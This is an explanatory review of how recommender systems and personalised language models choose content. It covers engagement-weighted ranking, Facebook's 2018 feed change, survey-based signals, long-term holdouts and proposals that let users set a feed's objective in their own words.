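# Redirecting recommendation and personalisation toward user wellbeing

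## How personalised systems choose, and what wellbeing can mean as their target

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, such as posts in a social media feed, films on a streaming homepage or products in an online shop. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. Personalisation is the wider practice of adapting what a system shows, suggests or says to what its operator knows or infers about the user. It now extends to chatbots, health apps and communication aids. Operators have tuned most large systems to increase engagement, meaning behaviour a platform can log, such as clicks, comments, watch time and return visits. Researchers, regulators and some operators have asked whether the same methods could serve the user's wellbeing instead.

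Recommender systems originally targeted users' ratings, not engagement. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop the non-profit held for researchers, journalists and platform staff, traces the history back to GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for the discussion forum Usenet. GroupLens asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix began with star ratings in much the same way. But few people will rate everything they read or watch, so designers turned to signals that required no extra effort from users, such as clicks on headlines or purchases.

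### From a billion items to one feed

Most large recommenders share a basic design, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) sets out in simplified form. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude selection then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. Models predict how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in various ways, and a formula combines the predictions into a ranking score. The system sorts the candidates by score, and often then adjusts the list as a whole so that one topic or source does not fill the top. The platform logs what the user does next, and engineers retrain the models on the log.

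X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can trace how it selects posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline. The system gathers about 1,700 posts, drops those older than 48 hours, and predicts 15 kinds of response to each of the rest. It scores each post by a weighted sum of these predictions, then applies multipliers. At the default settings, for example, the score of a reply from an account the viewer does not follow is multiplied by 0.5625. All 30 ranking weights in that release default to zero because X sets the working values elsewhere, so an auditor cannot tell from the code how the system weights each predicted response.

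Other services run simpler versions. *DRanker* (2026) describes the model that ranks titles on the Disney+ homepage. The model predicts an engagement score for each title and how long the engagement will last. Engineers retrain it several times a week on hundreds of millions of logged interactions.

In its plainest form the ranking score is a weighted sum,

$$S = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_Kp_K$$

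where each *p* is the predicted probability of one response and each *w* is the weight the platform gives to that response. In X's 2023 algorithm, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted for as much as 27 expected likes. Weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Li and Gao draw a distinction here that matters for everything later. The probabilities are forecasts, and engineers can check them against what users go on to do. The weights are a judgement about what each response is worth, and no amount of data about replies will show whether 13.5 or 5.0 is the right figure.

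An example with invented numbers shows how much that judgement matters. Post A is a provocative opinion about a city's parking rules, and post B is a clear guide to them. For each post, the platform predicts clicks, comments and how the user would answer if asked whether it was worth their time.

| | Click | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score from clicks and comments | Score with the survey answer added |
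|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| Post B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.75 |

With a weight of 1 for clicks and 10 for comments, A scores 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80 and B scores 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. A ranks first, although the user is more likely to click on B and more than twice as likely to think B worthwhile. If the platform adds the predicted survey answer with a weight of 2, A's score rises by 0.60 to 1.40 and B's by 1.40 to 1.75, so B ranks first. Any survey weight above 1.125 has this effect, even though the forecasts stay the same. Facebook has asked some of its users the "worth your time" question, and platforms train models to predict how everyone else would answer.

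### Learning from the result

A system that always shows its current best guess learns little about the items it never shows. One standard remedy is the contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks an action based on the current situation, observes a reward and adjusts its later choices. The name comes from the problem of a gambler dividing coins between the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", that has paid best so far and less-tried machines that might pay better. A health app with three possible evening messages, for example, mostly sends the one with the highest estimated reward for that kind of user at that hour, sometimes sends another, and updates its estimates each time.

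A bandit counts only the immediate reward and takes each situation as given. Reinforcement learning over a long horizon drops that simplification and chooses actions for the whole stream of rewards that may follow:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about a third of the value of the same reward now. A recommendation that earns no reward tonight can therefore be the best choice if it makes the next month go better. Choosing recommendations this way is difficult in practice because hundreds of other things also affect the next month, and Stray and colleagues list optimisation over months or years as an open problem. Valuing later reward also creates a risk that the system will increase it by changing what the person wants (a preference shift).

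With either method, an engineer chooses the reward. It can be clicks, a symptom score, or a paid panel's answers to daily surveys, which Partnership on AI suggested for reinforcement learning.

### Personalising a language model

Chatbots generate text rather than rank items, and developers personalise them in two main ways. With retrieval, the operator stores records about the user, such as past conversations, stated facts or earlier documents, and software selects some of them to add to the model's input with each new request. As *Less Is Personal* (2026) defines retrieval, the model itself stays the same for everyone. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters by training it further on a person's own writing or ratings.

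*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between retrieval and training. Retrieval works immediately, but a poor selection of records limits the answer. Training needs far more data than most individuals supply, takes more computing, and risks fitting the quirks of a small sample. An operator can also show users a stored record and delete it, whereas a pattern learned in training is hard to locate in the model's parameters. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now have memory that persists between conversations.

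Choosing which records to retrieve is also a recommendation problem. A record can closely match the question and still make the answer worse, for instance by repeating or contradicting another record. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026) therefore uses a contextual bandit to select records. The bandit's reward is how probable the selected records make a reference answer, which is again a proxy for helping the person.

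### What people do and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preference, what a person's behaviour suggests they want, from stated preference, what they say they want when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that ranking by engagement typically optimises for revealed preference.

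What a feed promotes can differ systematically from what its users value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users to place them on a standard scale of 19 human values, from humility to hedonism. They then scored posts on the same scale, both in the feed of accounts each user had chosen to follow and in the "For You" feed that the algorithm assembles. The algorithm was more likely to boost posts at odds with a user's values, according to *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Replies help to explain this, because people reply rarely and often to object, but the formula gives a reply much more weight than a like. The feed therefore fills with the sort of post the user argues with. Some people enjoy arguing, and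 the study measured only how well posts matched users' values, so it leaves open whether users were worse off.

Stated preferences are also an imperfect guide to what a person wants. Survey answers shift with the wording, respondents adjust them toward what others would approve of, and most users never answer at all. In *Better Feeds*, a report by an expert group on recommender policy, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) prefer to grade signals by how deliberate, effortful, explicit and unambiguous they are. A bookmark ranks above a like on a video the user barely watched. They note that this grading has exceptions. For example, a long comment takes effort and looks deliberate, but it may be an impulsive rant.

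### The meanings of wellbeing

User wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them. Stray and colleagues find little consensus on any more precise definition, and studies in this field measure at least five things under that name. Momentary mood is how someone feels right now. Life satisfaction is a judgement of one's life as a whole, which surveys measure by asking people how far they agree with statements like "The conditions of my life are excellent". Clinicians count symptoms, such as poor sleep or persistent worry. Daily functioning is whether the person gets to work, keeps up with friends and cooks dinner. Endorsement is a later, considered judgement that something was worth the time.

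Suppose a woman who sleeps badly watches a crime series until one in the morning, with each episode starting automatically after the last. Her mood is good all evening, but she sleeps only four hours, which worsens her symptoms, and her functioning suffers when she misses a meeting. Her life satisfaction probably doesn't change. The next day she endorses the first two episodes and regrets the others, but a month later, after long conversations with her sister about the plot, she may endorse them all. At eleven o'clock, a system rewarded for her mood would start the next episode, while one rewarded for her sleep would suggest stopping. A sad documentary about her father's illness could have the opposite effect, lowering her mood that night but leading her to endorse it strongly afterwards.

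A claim that a system improves wellbeing therefore means little unless it specifies how wellbeing is measured. For example, the "long-term user value" that Moehring and colleagues want platforms to pursue refers to a person's deliberative, forward-looking preferences, so it is much closer to a measure of endorsement than to a measure of symptoms.

Measures also use different scales, so researchers compare effects in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average. If scores on a scale average 50 with an SD of 10, an effect of 0.1 SD moves the average by one point, and would move someone in the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 54th percentile. Stray and colleagues cite a long-running study in which social media use was associated with a fall of 0.05 to 0.08 SD in self-reported mental health, or 0.5 to 0.8 points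 on that scale. A small average effect can include larger effects on a few people. They also caution that most such studies cannot separate the effects of the ranking algorithm from those of everything else about social media.

### Goodhart's law and Facebook's 2018 change

Whichever meaning of wellbeing a designer picks, the system will optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its meaning once people make it a target. Early news recommenders, for example, treated a click on a headline as a sign that the story was valuable, which was a fair guess for ordinary headlines. But a system that searches thousands of items for the most clickable ones will find some that attract clicks for reasons other than value, and the harder it searches, the more of them it finds. Selection alone might only waste some of the improvement.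 The problem gets worse when publishers notice what the system rewards and start writing clickbait, because clicks then stop indicating value even among the headlines the system has to choose from.

The best-documented case comes from Facebook, which was trying to escape that trap. In January 2018 the company announced a News Feed that would be more about connecting with people and less about "consuming media in isolation", as Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, put it in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (2018). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for wellbeing than interaction, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal documents give a further motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article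 based on them, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people would eventually leave.

The new target was "meaningful social interactions". To measure it, Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare, with multipliers for how closely the two people were connected. Reactions earned more than likes because the company thought they showed a stronger emotional impression, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The weakness of this scoring was that a bitter quarrel under a post could earn as many points as a warm conversation.

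Parts of the plan worked. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, the drop in comments slowed, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But many users surveyed by Facebook's data scientists that summer said their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive material now spread the furthest; a list mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook researchers that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%.

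This is evidence about incentives more than about anyone's wellbeing. BuzzFeed had traffic at stake, the Polish figure is the team's own estimate, and the user surveys covered the quality of the feed, not mood or life satisfaction. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing in the United States for decades before the platform existed. That fairly answers the charge that Facebook caused them, but it does not address the narrower finding by the company's own staff that the formula rewarded anger.

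Facebook tried to repair the score, part of which came from predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing that part for civic and health posts slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Staff then proposed going further. Facebook had adopted meaningful social interactions as a metric in the name of wellbeing, and Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it reduced that metric much, according to an internal memo.

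People who want personalisation to serve its users better disagree about what to change. Some would keep the current systems but have them optimise a better measure, built from surveys, signals users give deliberately and long experiments. Others would let users set the objective, as in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), where people choose weights for the values they want their feed to express. Sceptics of both approaches would limit personalisation, for example by requiring chronological feeds or making users opt in. Some designers leave the general feed alone and build tools for a specific need, such as treating depression, communicating without a voice or remembering the day's events, which leaves a narrower goal to agree on.

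## The case for optimising a better measure of user value

Some people would keep personalised feeds but change what the feeds optimise for. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-authors from universities and platforms have argued for this. Moehring and colleagues, an expert group, take the same view in *Better Feeds*. *Design Sketches* (2026), a set of proposals from the research organisation Forethought, describes what such a feed could look like.

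Advocates of better measures still see some value in engagement. In the podcast interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Stray says that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. But a single click is ambiguous, because the log looks the same whether the reader found the article useful or infuriating.

On this view, personalisation is part of the remedy. Moehring and colleagues cite research in which it raised users' satisfaction and made good material easier to find. A feed that served people better would also need to know something about them. Diet videos, for example, may be fine for most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) note in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, an account of a workshop with staff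 from seven platforms. Moehring and colleagues conclude that a law that removes personalisation to stop the harms of engagement ranking "aims at the wrong target".

Proponents of this approach want platforms to optimise for long-term user value, or what people want on reflection. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), a short companion to *Better Feeds*, ranks the evidence for it. Settings that users choose for themselves come first. Where those are missing, a platform can look at which accounts people follow, survey a sample of users, or predict everyone else's answers from the sample. The paper does not accept behaviour alone as evidence, however well it correlates with an inferred preference. Forethought proposes a feed that is still engaging in the moment but that people would be happy, weeks later, to have viewed. Both proposals aim for content that users endorse,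 which does not guarantee wellbeing, since a person could endorse everything in such a feed and still sleep badly.

### Two selves and a bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a mathematical model on the example of a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. The platform in the model is like a well-meaning host, with no advertisers to please. Its only goal is to make users happy, but all it can observe is how long they stay.

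The user in the model scrolls through items one at a time and has two selves. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four quantities settle what happens:

- *p*, which the paper calls moreishness, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.
- *q*, the span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
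- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done instead in the time one item takes.

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self still wants more, each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self may keep going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives the expected value of a visit, *S*, and its expected length, *T*:

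$$S = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If *S* would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average. The platform then makes its content steadily more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items consumed (*T*) | Value of the visit (*S*) |
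|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

An engineer who saw only the middle column would count every step down to the fourth row as a success, even though the value of a visit fell by 90%. The next small step makes the user quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues think this user resembles the heavy users who one day announce that they are deleting their accounts.

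Longer sessions can also be better for the user. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to 8/9, the user again consumes nine items, as in the third row, but the visit is worth 18 instead of 6. Session length cannot distinguish the two cases.

Gripping items are often more enjoyable on reflection too, so moreish content is not always bad. If each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that *v* = 3 + *p*, the value of a visit rises to about 11.5 when *p* is near 0.55 and then falls. Engagement keeps rising until *p* is near 0.94, where the visit is worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove more generally that when the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it is either more moreish than the most valuable content or holds people's interest for longer with less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have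 done. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising value directly.

A platform needs to find out which situation it is in, and a survey can help by measuring how far people overshoot what they intended. Someone who meant to look at five items and looked at nine has overshot by four, and in the model an average overshoot of four implies a *p* of 0.8. Overshoot would be a poor target, though, because it is zero for someone who never opens the app.

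The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, that content is much the same throughout a session, and that people can judge in advance what a visit will be worth. It shows that a well-meaning platform could go badly wrong by optimising for engagement, but finding out whether real platforms do would require data.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues looked for the gap on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used the site at least a few times a week, and had them install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the engagement-based algorithm would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw the tweets from both sets in random order and reported, for each one, whether they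 wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions its author expressed and how it made them feel. Because the comparison feed came from accounts that participants had chosen to follow, their choice of accounts could not explain the differences between the two sets.

Twitter's engagement-ranking algorithm picked angrier tweets than the chronological feed did (by 0.47 SD), with more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Users said they wanted the algorithm's picks slightly more than the chronological ones across all subjects (0.06 SD), but less among political tweets (0.18 SD). The overall gain is small for an algorithm that, according to Twitter's internal experiments, made people spend more time on the site.

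The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest of the twenty or so. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's. However, nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Individual users may want this, but it could leave people hearing less from those they disagree with. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and did not tilt further toward the reader's side. That fix relies on the researchers' own judgement that less hostility is better, since users had rated the tied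 tweets equally.

Engagement ranking had already selected about half of the tweets in the pool, so civil posts by political opponents may have been scarce in it. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. And nobody lived with the simulated feed, so the audit says nothing about mood or life satisfaction over time. (The Prosocial Ranking Challenge has since tested alternative rankings on live feeds.)

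Another objection is that people adapt. Posters write what the ranking rewards, and users follow accounts that the algorithm showed them, so even the chronological feed in this study partly reflects years of engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues note that the algorithm's long-run effect on content may be larger than the one they measured. Posters would adapt to a new target too. If a platform ranked by predicted answers to "do you want more like this?", they would learn what gets a high prediction. Supporters can reply that this would at least be a better thing to learn. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, told Hendrix that publishers complained that the company's incentives led them to put out material they weren't proud of. Platforms also choose at random whom to survey, so organised groups find survey answers harder to flood than likes or reports. But random surveys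 don't stop posters from gaming the predictor, so a platform would have to keep collecting new answers and retraining it.

### From a few answers to a ranking signal

Because so few people answer surveys, platforms have to predict most of the answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said they already used survey answers this way.

The platform first picks users and items at random and asks the users about the items. Ideally it includes items the user skipped, because otherwise the answers come mainly from people who liked them. Workshop participants had found that wording made a large difference, for example between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Nearly everyone answers 4 or 5 on five-point scales, and "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. This may be why YouTube once offered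 options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Engineers then train a model on the answers so it can estimate how people who were never asked would respond. Its inputs are things the platform knows about every user and item, such as the topic, the person's past behaviour and how others responded. The technique is the same as for predicting clicks, but the predictions are weaker. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in the answers.

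Predictions this weak are a poor guide to what one person thinks of one post, but they are still useful across many posts. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the tenth of items with the highest predictions would score about 0.35 standard deviations above average on people's actual answers. Accuracy also varies by subject. The same model may predict answers well for posts about cats and badly for posts about politics, so the platform may need to ask more questions about subjects where the model is less accurate. The platform can also give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply, though this corrects only for differences it can observe.

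Next, the platform adds the predicted answer to the ranking score as a separately weighted term, as in the parking example. Finally, it tests the new score on a random group of users. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

### "How likely are you to return?"

*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, gives an unusually full account of the whole process. The researchers asked people who had just been shown a video on a large social media platform how likely they were to come back there for similar posts. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they asked other users whether a video had been worth their time or how well it matched their interests.

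They then tried to predict who would come back the next day. The baseline model used the person's behaviour over the previous 28 days, activity on the same day, details of the video and demographics. Adding the answer to one survey question at a time gave these results:

| Answer added to the model | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
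| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a real difference. To use it in the feed, the researchers trained a simple model to estimate the probability that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely" about a given video. Videos with a probability above 0.76 got a fixed bonus in their ranking score. Those below 0.38 got a penalty that grew as the probability fell, and the scores of videos in between didn't change.

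The live test ran for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or one extra session in about 3,300, with a margin of error that nearly reached zero. Other changes were larger. Reports of bad content fell by 1.4%, and use of the "not interested" button fell by 2.6%. (The paper labels these figures as percentages in one place and percentage points in another; percentages seem the likelier reading.)

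The Kleinberg model gives some reason to think that a feed that brings people back does them good, because in it the reflective self decides whether to open the app. A return visit is therefore better evidence of value than a long session. But it shows only that the visit is worth more than nothing. In the table above, the user whose visits are worth 1 returns just as the user whose visits are worth 10 does. Outside the model the evidence is weaker still, since people also open apps out of habit. A smoker, for example, would correctly say they were very likely to buy another packet, even though smoking harms them.

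The offline results add to the doubt. "Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to asking whether users endorse what they watched, but the answers did not help the researchers predict any better who would return. Perhaps the bar was too low for the answers to be informative. Or perhaps what people think worthwhile differs from what brings them back the next day, in which case optimising for return will not give them what they think worthwhile. Bakhshi and colleagues say that a next-day prediction and a two-week test do not establish longer-run value to users. The best evidence of benefit in their paper is the fall in complaints, which suggests that people saw fewer things they actively disliked.

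### Waiting long enough

A two-week test can also lead a team to the wrong conclusion, because the effect of a ranking change can reverse over months or years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite, removing many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were seeing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

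Moehring and colleagues propose long-term holdouts, groups of users whose version of the platform stays frozen, except for urgent safety fixes, while everyone else gets the year's changes. Platforms would start a new holdout each year and keep it for at least 12 months. They would compare how many people in each group were still active after one, six and twelve months, survey both groups about their experience, and publish the results. The holdout would resemble the whole user base but include extra users from higher-risk groups, such as minors and the heaviest 1% of users. An outside auditor would check the comparison, because a platform could make its new feed look good by letting the holdout's prediction models go out of date.

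A holdout has limits even when the platform runs it honestly. It measures the year's changes together, so it can't show which of them helped. People in the holdout still read posts by others who write for the current algorithm. Because a holdout compares two versions of the platform, it would miss any harm that both cause equally. Satisfaction scores also mean little without retention figures, because users who left in disgust don't answer the survey at month twelve.

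The deeper difficulty is that the effects on wellbeing seem to be very small. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as general wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01 SD. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout and found no difference in general wellbeing, although wellbeing was the stated reason for the change.

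Engineers can't optimise feeds for wellbeing if it barely moves in very large experiments. But an average change of 1% might be a 10% change for a tenth of users, and none of these experiments captures what happens when publishers change what they make. The workshop participants had more success with narrower aims. One platform was able to reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but found it quite difficult to raise general wellbeing. The case for a better measure is therefore stronger when the measure is specific, such as how many people report bullying or regret last night's session.

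### Ratings in hindsight, and a system that discourages long sessions

Forethought would collect judgements later and from fewer people. In its design, software gathers candidate items from many sources, paying for access where necessary, and models what each user endorses, mainly from ratings they give a few days after seeing an item. The system also tracks what users are naturally drawn to, which items led to other things they found worthwhile, and when they would rather have taken a walk or a nap. Users can steer it with requests in plain words, and occasional longer interviews check whether its model of them is accurate. These different kinds of evidence are meant to correct one another, so that the system doesn't maximise any single measure.

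Forethought calls this a rough research note, and nobody has yet tested the full design. The note raises the obvious objection that people may not be able to say, looking back, which items did them good. Memory must be part of the problem, since someone who scrolled past 200 posts on Monday will recall only a handful on Thursday, probably the most striking ones. Moods change too, and an article that seemed a waste of time on Thursday may turn out to be useful in March. But an immediate rating has the opposite fault, because the item may still be influencing the person. Asking about the same item immediately and again a week later would at least show how often the answers differ and for what kinds of content. Where they agree, the immediate rating, which is easier to collect, is enough.

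A good system also needs plenty of data on what people endorse, but few people will supply it until the system is good. Forethought suggests starting with people who want the product enough to put up with clumsy questions, and using occasional in-depth reviews to calibrate predictions made from data that is easier to get. These early users would be unusual, however, so their answers might not generalise to everyone else.

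Another approach drops the ratings and rewards part of the recommender for limiting use. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) tried this on simulated users in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*. One module earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other earns a point when the user avoids content and loses one when a session runs long. Each simulated user acts partly from habit and partly from planning, in proportions that vary between users. A brief session has a 50% chance of turning into a long one, which has bad after-effects.

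A recommender built purely for engagement drove most users into compulsive use when most content was addictive to them, and gradually lost users when most of it wasn't. Adding the opposing module reduced compulsive use, but many users then left the platform altogether. Results were best when every interaction updated both modules, with more users alternating between short sessions and healthier activities. The researchers say this did not reduce engagement, though their published abstract gives no effect sizes.

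The simulation shows that the two goals can coexist under rules the researchers chose, including how people get hooked and what harm follows, but not that they coexist in the real world. It also makes much the same assumption as the Kleinberg model, that a person has an impulsive side and a sensible one, so it isn't independent evidence for that idea. Its most useful result may be the failure of the simpler version, in which discouraging use drove people away.

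### The cost to platforms that live on advertising

A platform paid by advertisers can lose revenue when people use it less, even if they don't leave. Each item a user scrolls past is a chance to show an advertisement, and each click improves the data for targeting the next one. In the worked example, cutting moreishness from 0.9 to 0 makes a visit ten times as valuable to the user but shortens it from 14 items to 5. If the platform earns the same amount per item, that user would have to visit nearly three times as often for it to earn as much as before.

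Supporters reply that better feeds make up for their losses by retaining users, and the YouTube and Facebook experiments show this happening. Moehring and colleagues also cite studies in which ranking by other values reduced engagement by only a low to moderate amount. In the Hendrix interview, Stray says that platforms have already made the change to a large extent. No big platform has ranked by engagement alone for about a decade, and smaller ones may not know what the large ones have learned, because companies treat it as a trade secret. Iyer adds another obstacle, which is that it is hard to persuade a team to accept worse numbers now for a benefit that may take two years to appear.

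Those answers cover the easy cases. Removing clickbait and tabloid videos was good for business in the end, and the Meta survey signal raised sessions by 0.03%. Neither result shows what would happen if a company gave up most of the scrolling that its users regret. Moehring and colleagues say that misaligned incentives are the core reason alternative designs are so rare, and they look to regulation to change this. Besides holdouts, they want platforms to publish the metrics by which they judge the teams that build recommenders. A company that judges those teams only on engagement would then have to disclose this, and auditors would check that the published metrics were the ones the company actually used.

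Forethought looks to competition instead, either from add-ons that filter existing feeds or from new services that people pay for directly. It expects the platforms to resist add-ons, which would take attention away from the content that earns them money. A subscription removes the advertising motive but not the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. A service with no advertisers can still mistake hours watched for value, so it would also need to ask its subscribers what they value.

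## The case for letting users set the objective

A platform that surveys its users still decides which questions to ask and how much the answers count. Supporters of user control object that nobody is entitled to define another adult's wellbeing, so a recommender's objective should come from the user's own words. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, argue that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place", so the only question is who picks the values.

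One reason to let users set the objective is that they know things no log or survey contains, for example that they have an exam on Friday or have just stopped drinking. They can also describe, in a sentence, an aim that the platform never thought to measure. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a feed that keeps a list of the user's written instructions, with buttons beside each one to strengthen or weaken it. People who habitually click on "addictive" posts could then choose to see fewer of them, and change their minds later.

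Letting users set the objective doesn't guarantee wellbeing, since people can ask for things that are bad for them. Supporters accept that risk, much as most people accept it for what adults read or eat. But their position depends on practical matters, such as whether software can rank content based on a user's written description of what they want, and whether users will write one.

### From a written request to a new ranking

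The obvious method is to have a language model rate how well every item fits the request. With billions of items, that would take billions of model calls each time somebody typed something. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, do the expensive work in advance instead. They built their system for films:

1. One language model wrote a summary of each film in MovieLens, a public dataset of about 32 million ratings of 87,000 films. Another invented requests that users might make, some simple ("need something short") and some about changing tastes or personal growth.
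2. A third model rated how well randomly chosen films met each request, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, to get finer scores than whole numbers. This produced 220,000 training examples.
3. The researchers then trained a pair of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. One encodes the user and the request, and the other encodes the film. Training adjusts both until the product of the two lists (their dot product) comes close to the large model's rating. Training a cheap model to imitate an expensive one in this way is called distillation.
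4. The system computes the films' lists once and stores them. When a user types a request, it computes one new list and multiplies it with the stored ones.

Carroll and colleagues estimate that, for ten million items and a thousand simultaneous requests, this is at least 100 million times more efficient than having the large model rate every item. It needs little enough computation to use when the system first picks its candidates, before the final ranking. Otherwise, a request for long history documentaries would achieve little if the system had already discarded them all.

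The predicted rating then joins the ranking score as one more weighted term:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \text{base}(u,i) + w\,v(u,i,r)$$

Here *base* is the existing score of item *i* for user *u*, *v* is the predicted fit with request *r*, and *w* is the weight of the request. In practice the researchers got better results by ranking all the films separately on each measure and taking a weighted average of each film's two ranks.

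Suppose film A ranks 2nd by predicted engagement and 900th by fit with the user's request, while film B ranks 3,000th by engagement and 5th by fit. If both rankings count equally, A's average position is 451 and B's is about 1,503, so the user still sees A first. B overtakes A only when the request has more than about 77% of the weight. Whoever sets this weight, *w*, therefore decides how much the request counts. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually choose such weights by experiment, but could let users choose this one. A platform that tuned it to protect engagement would follow requests only to the extent that engagement didn't suffer.

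Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films, tested the system. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using written requests plus filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes using the filters alone. The order varied. The weight on the request was 0.995, close to the maximum.

| | Requests and filters | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Felt in control (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |
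| Found it easy to express preferences (1–7) | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
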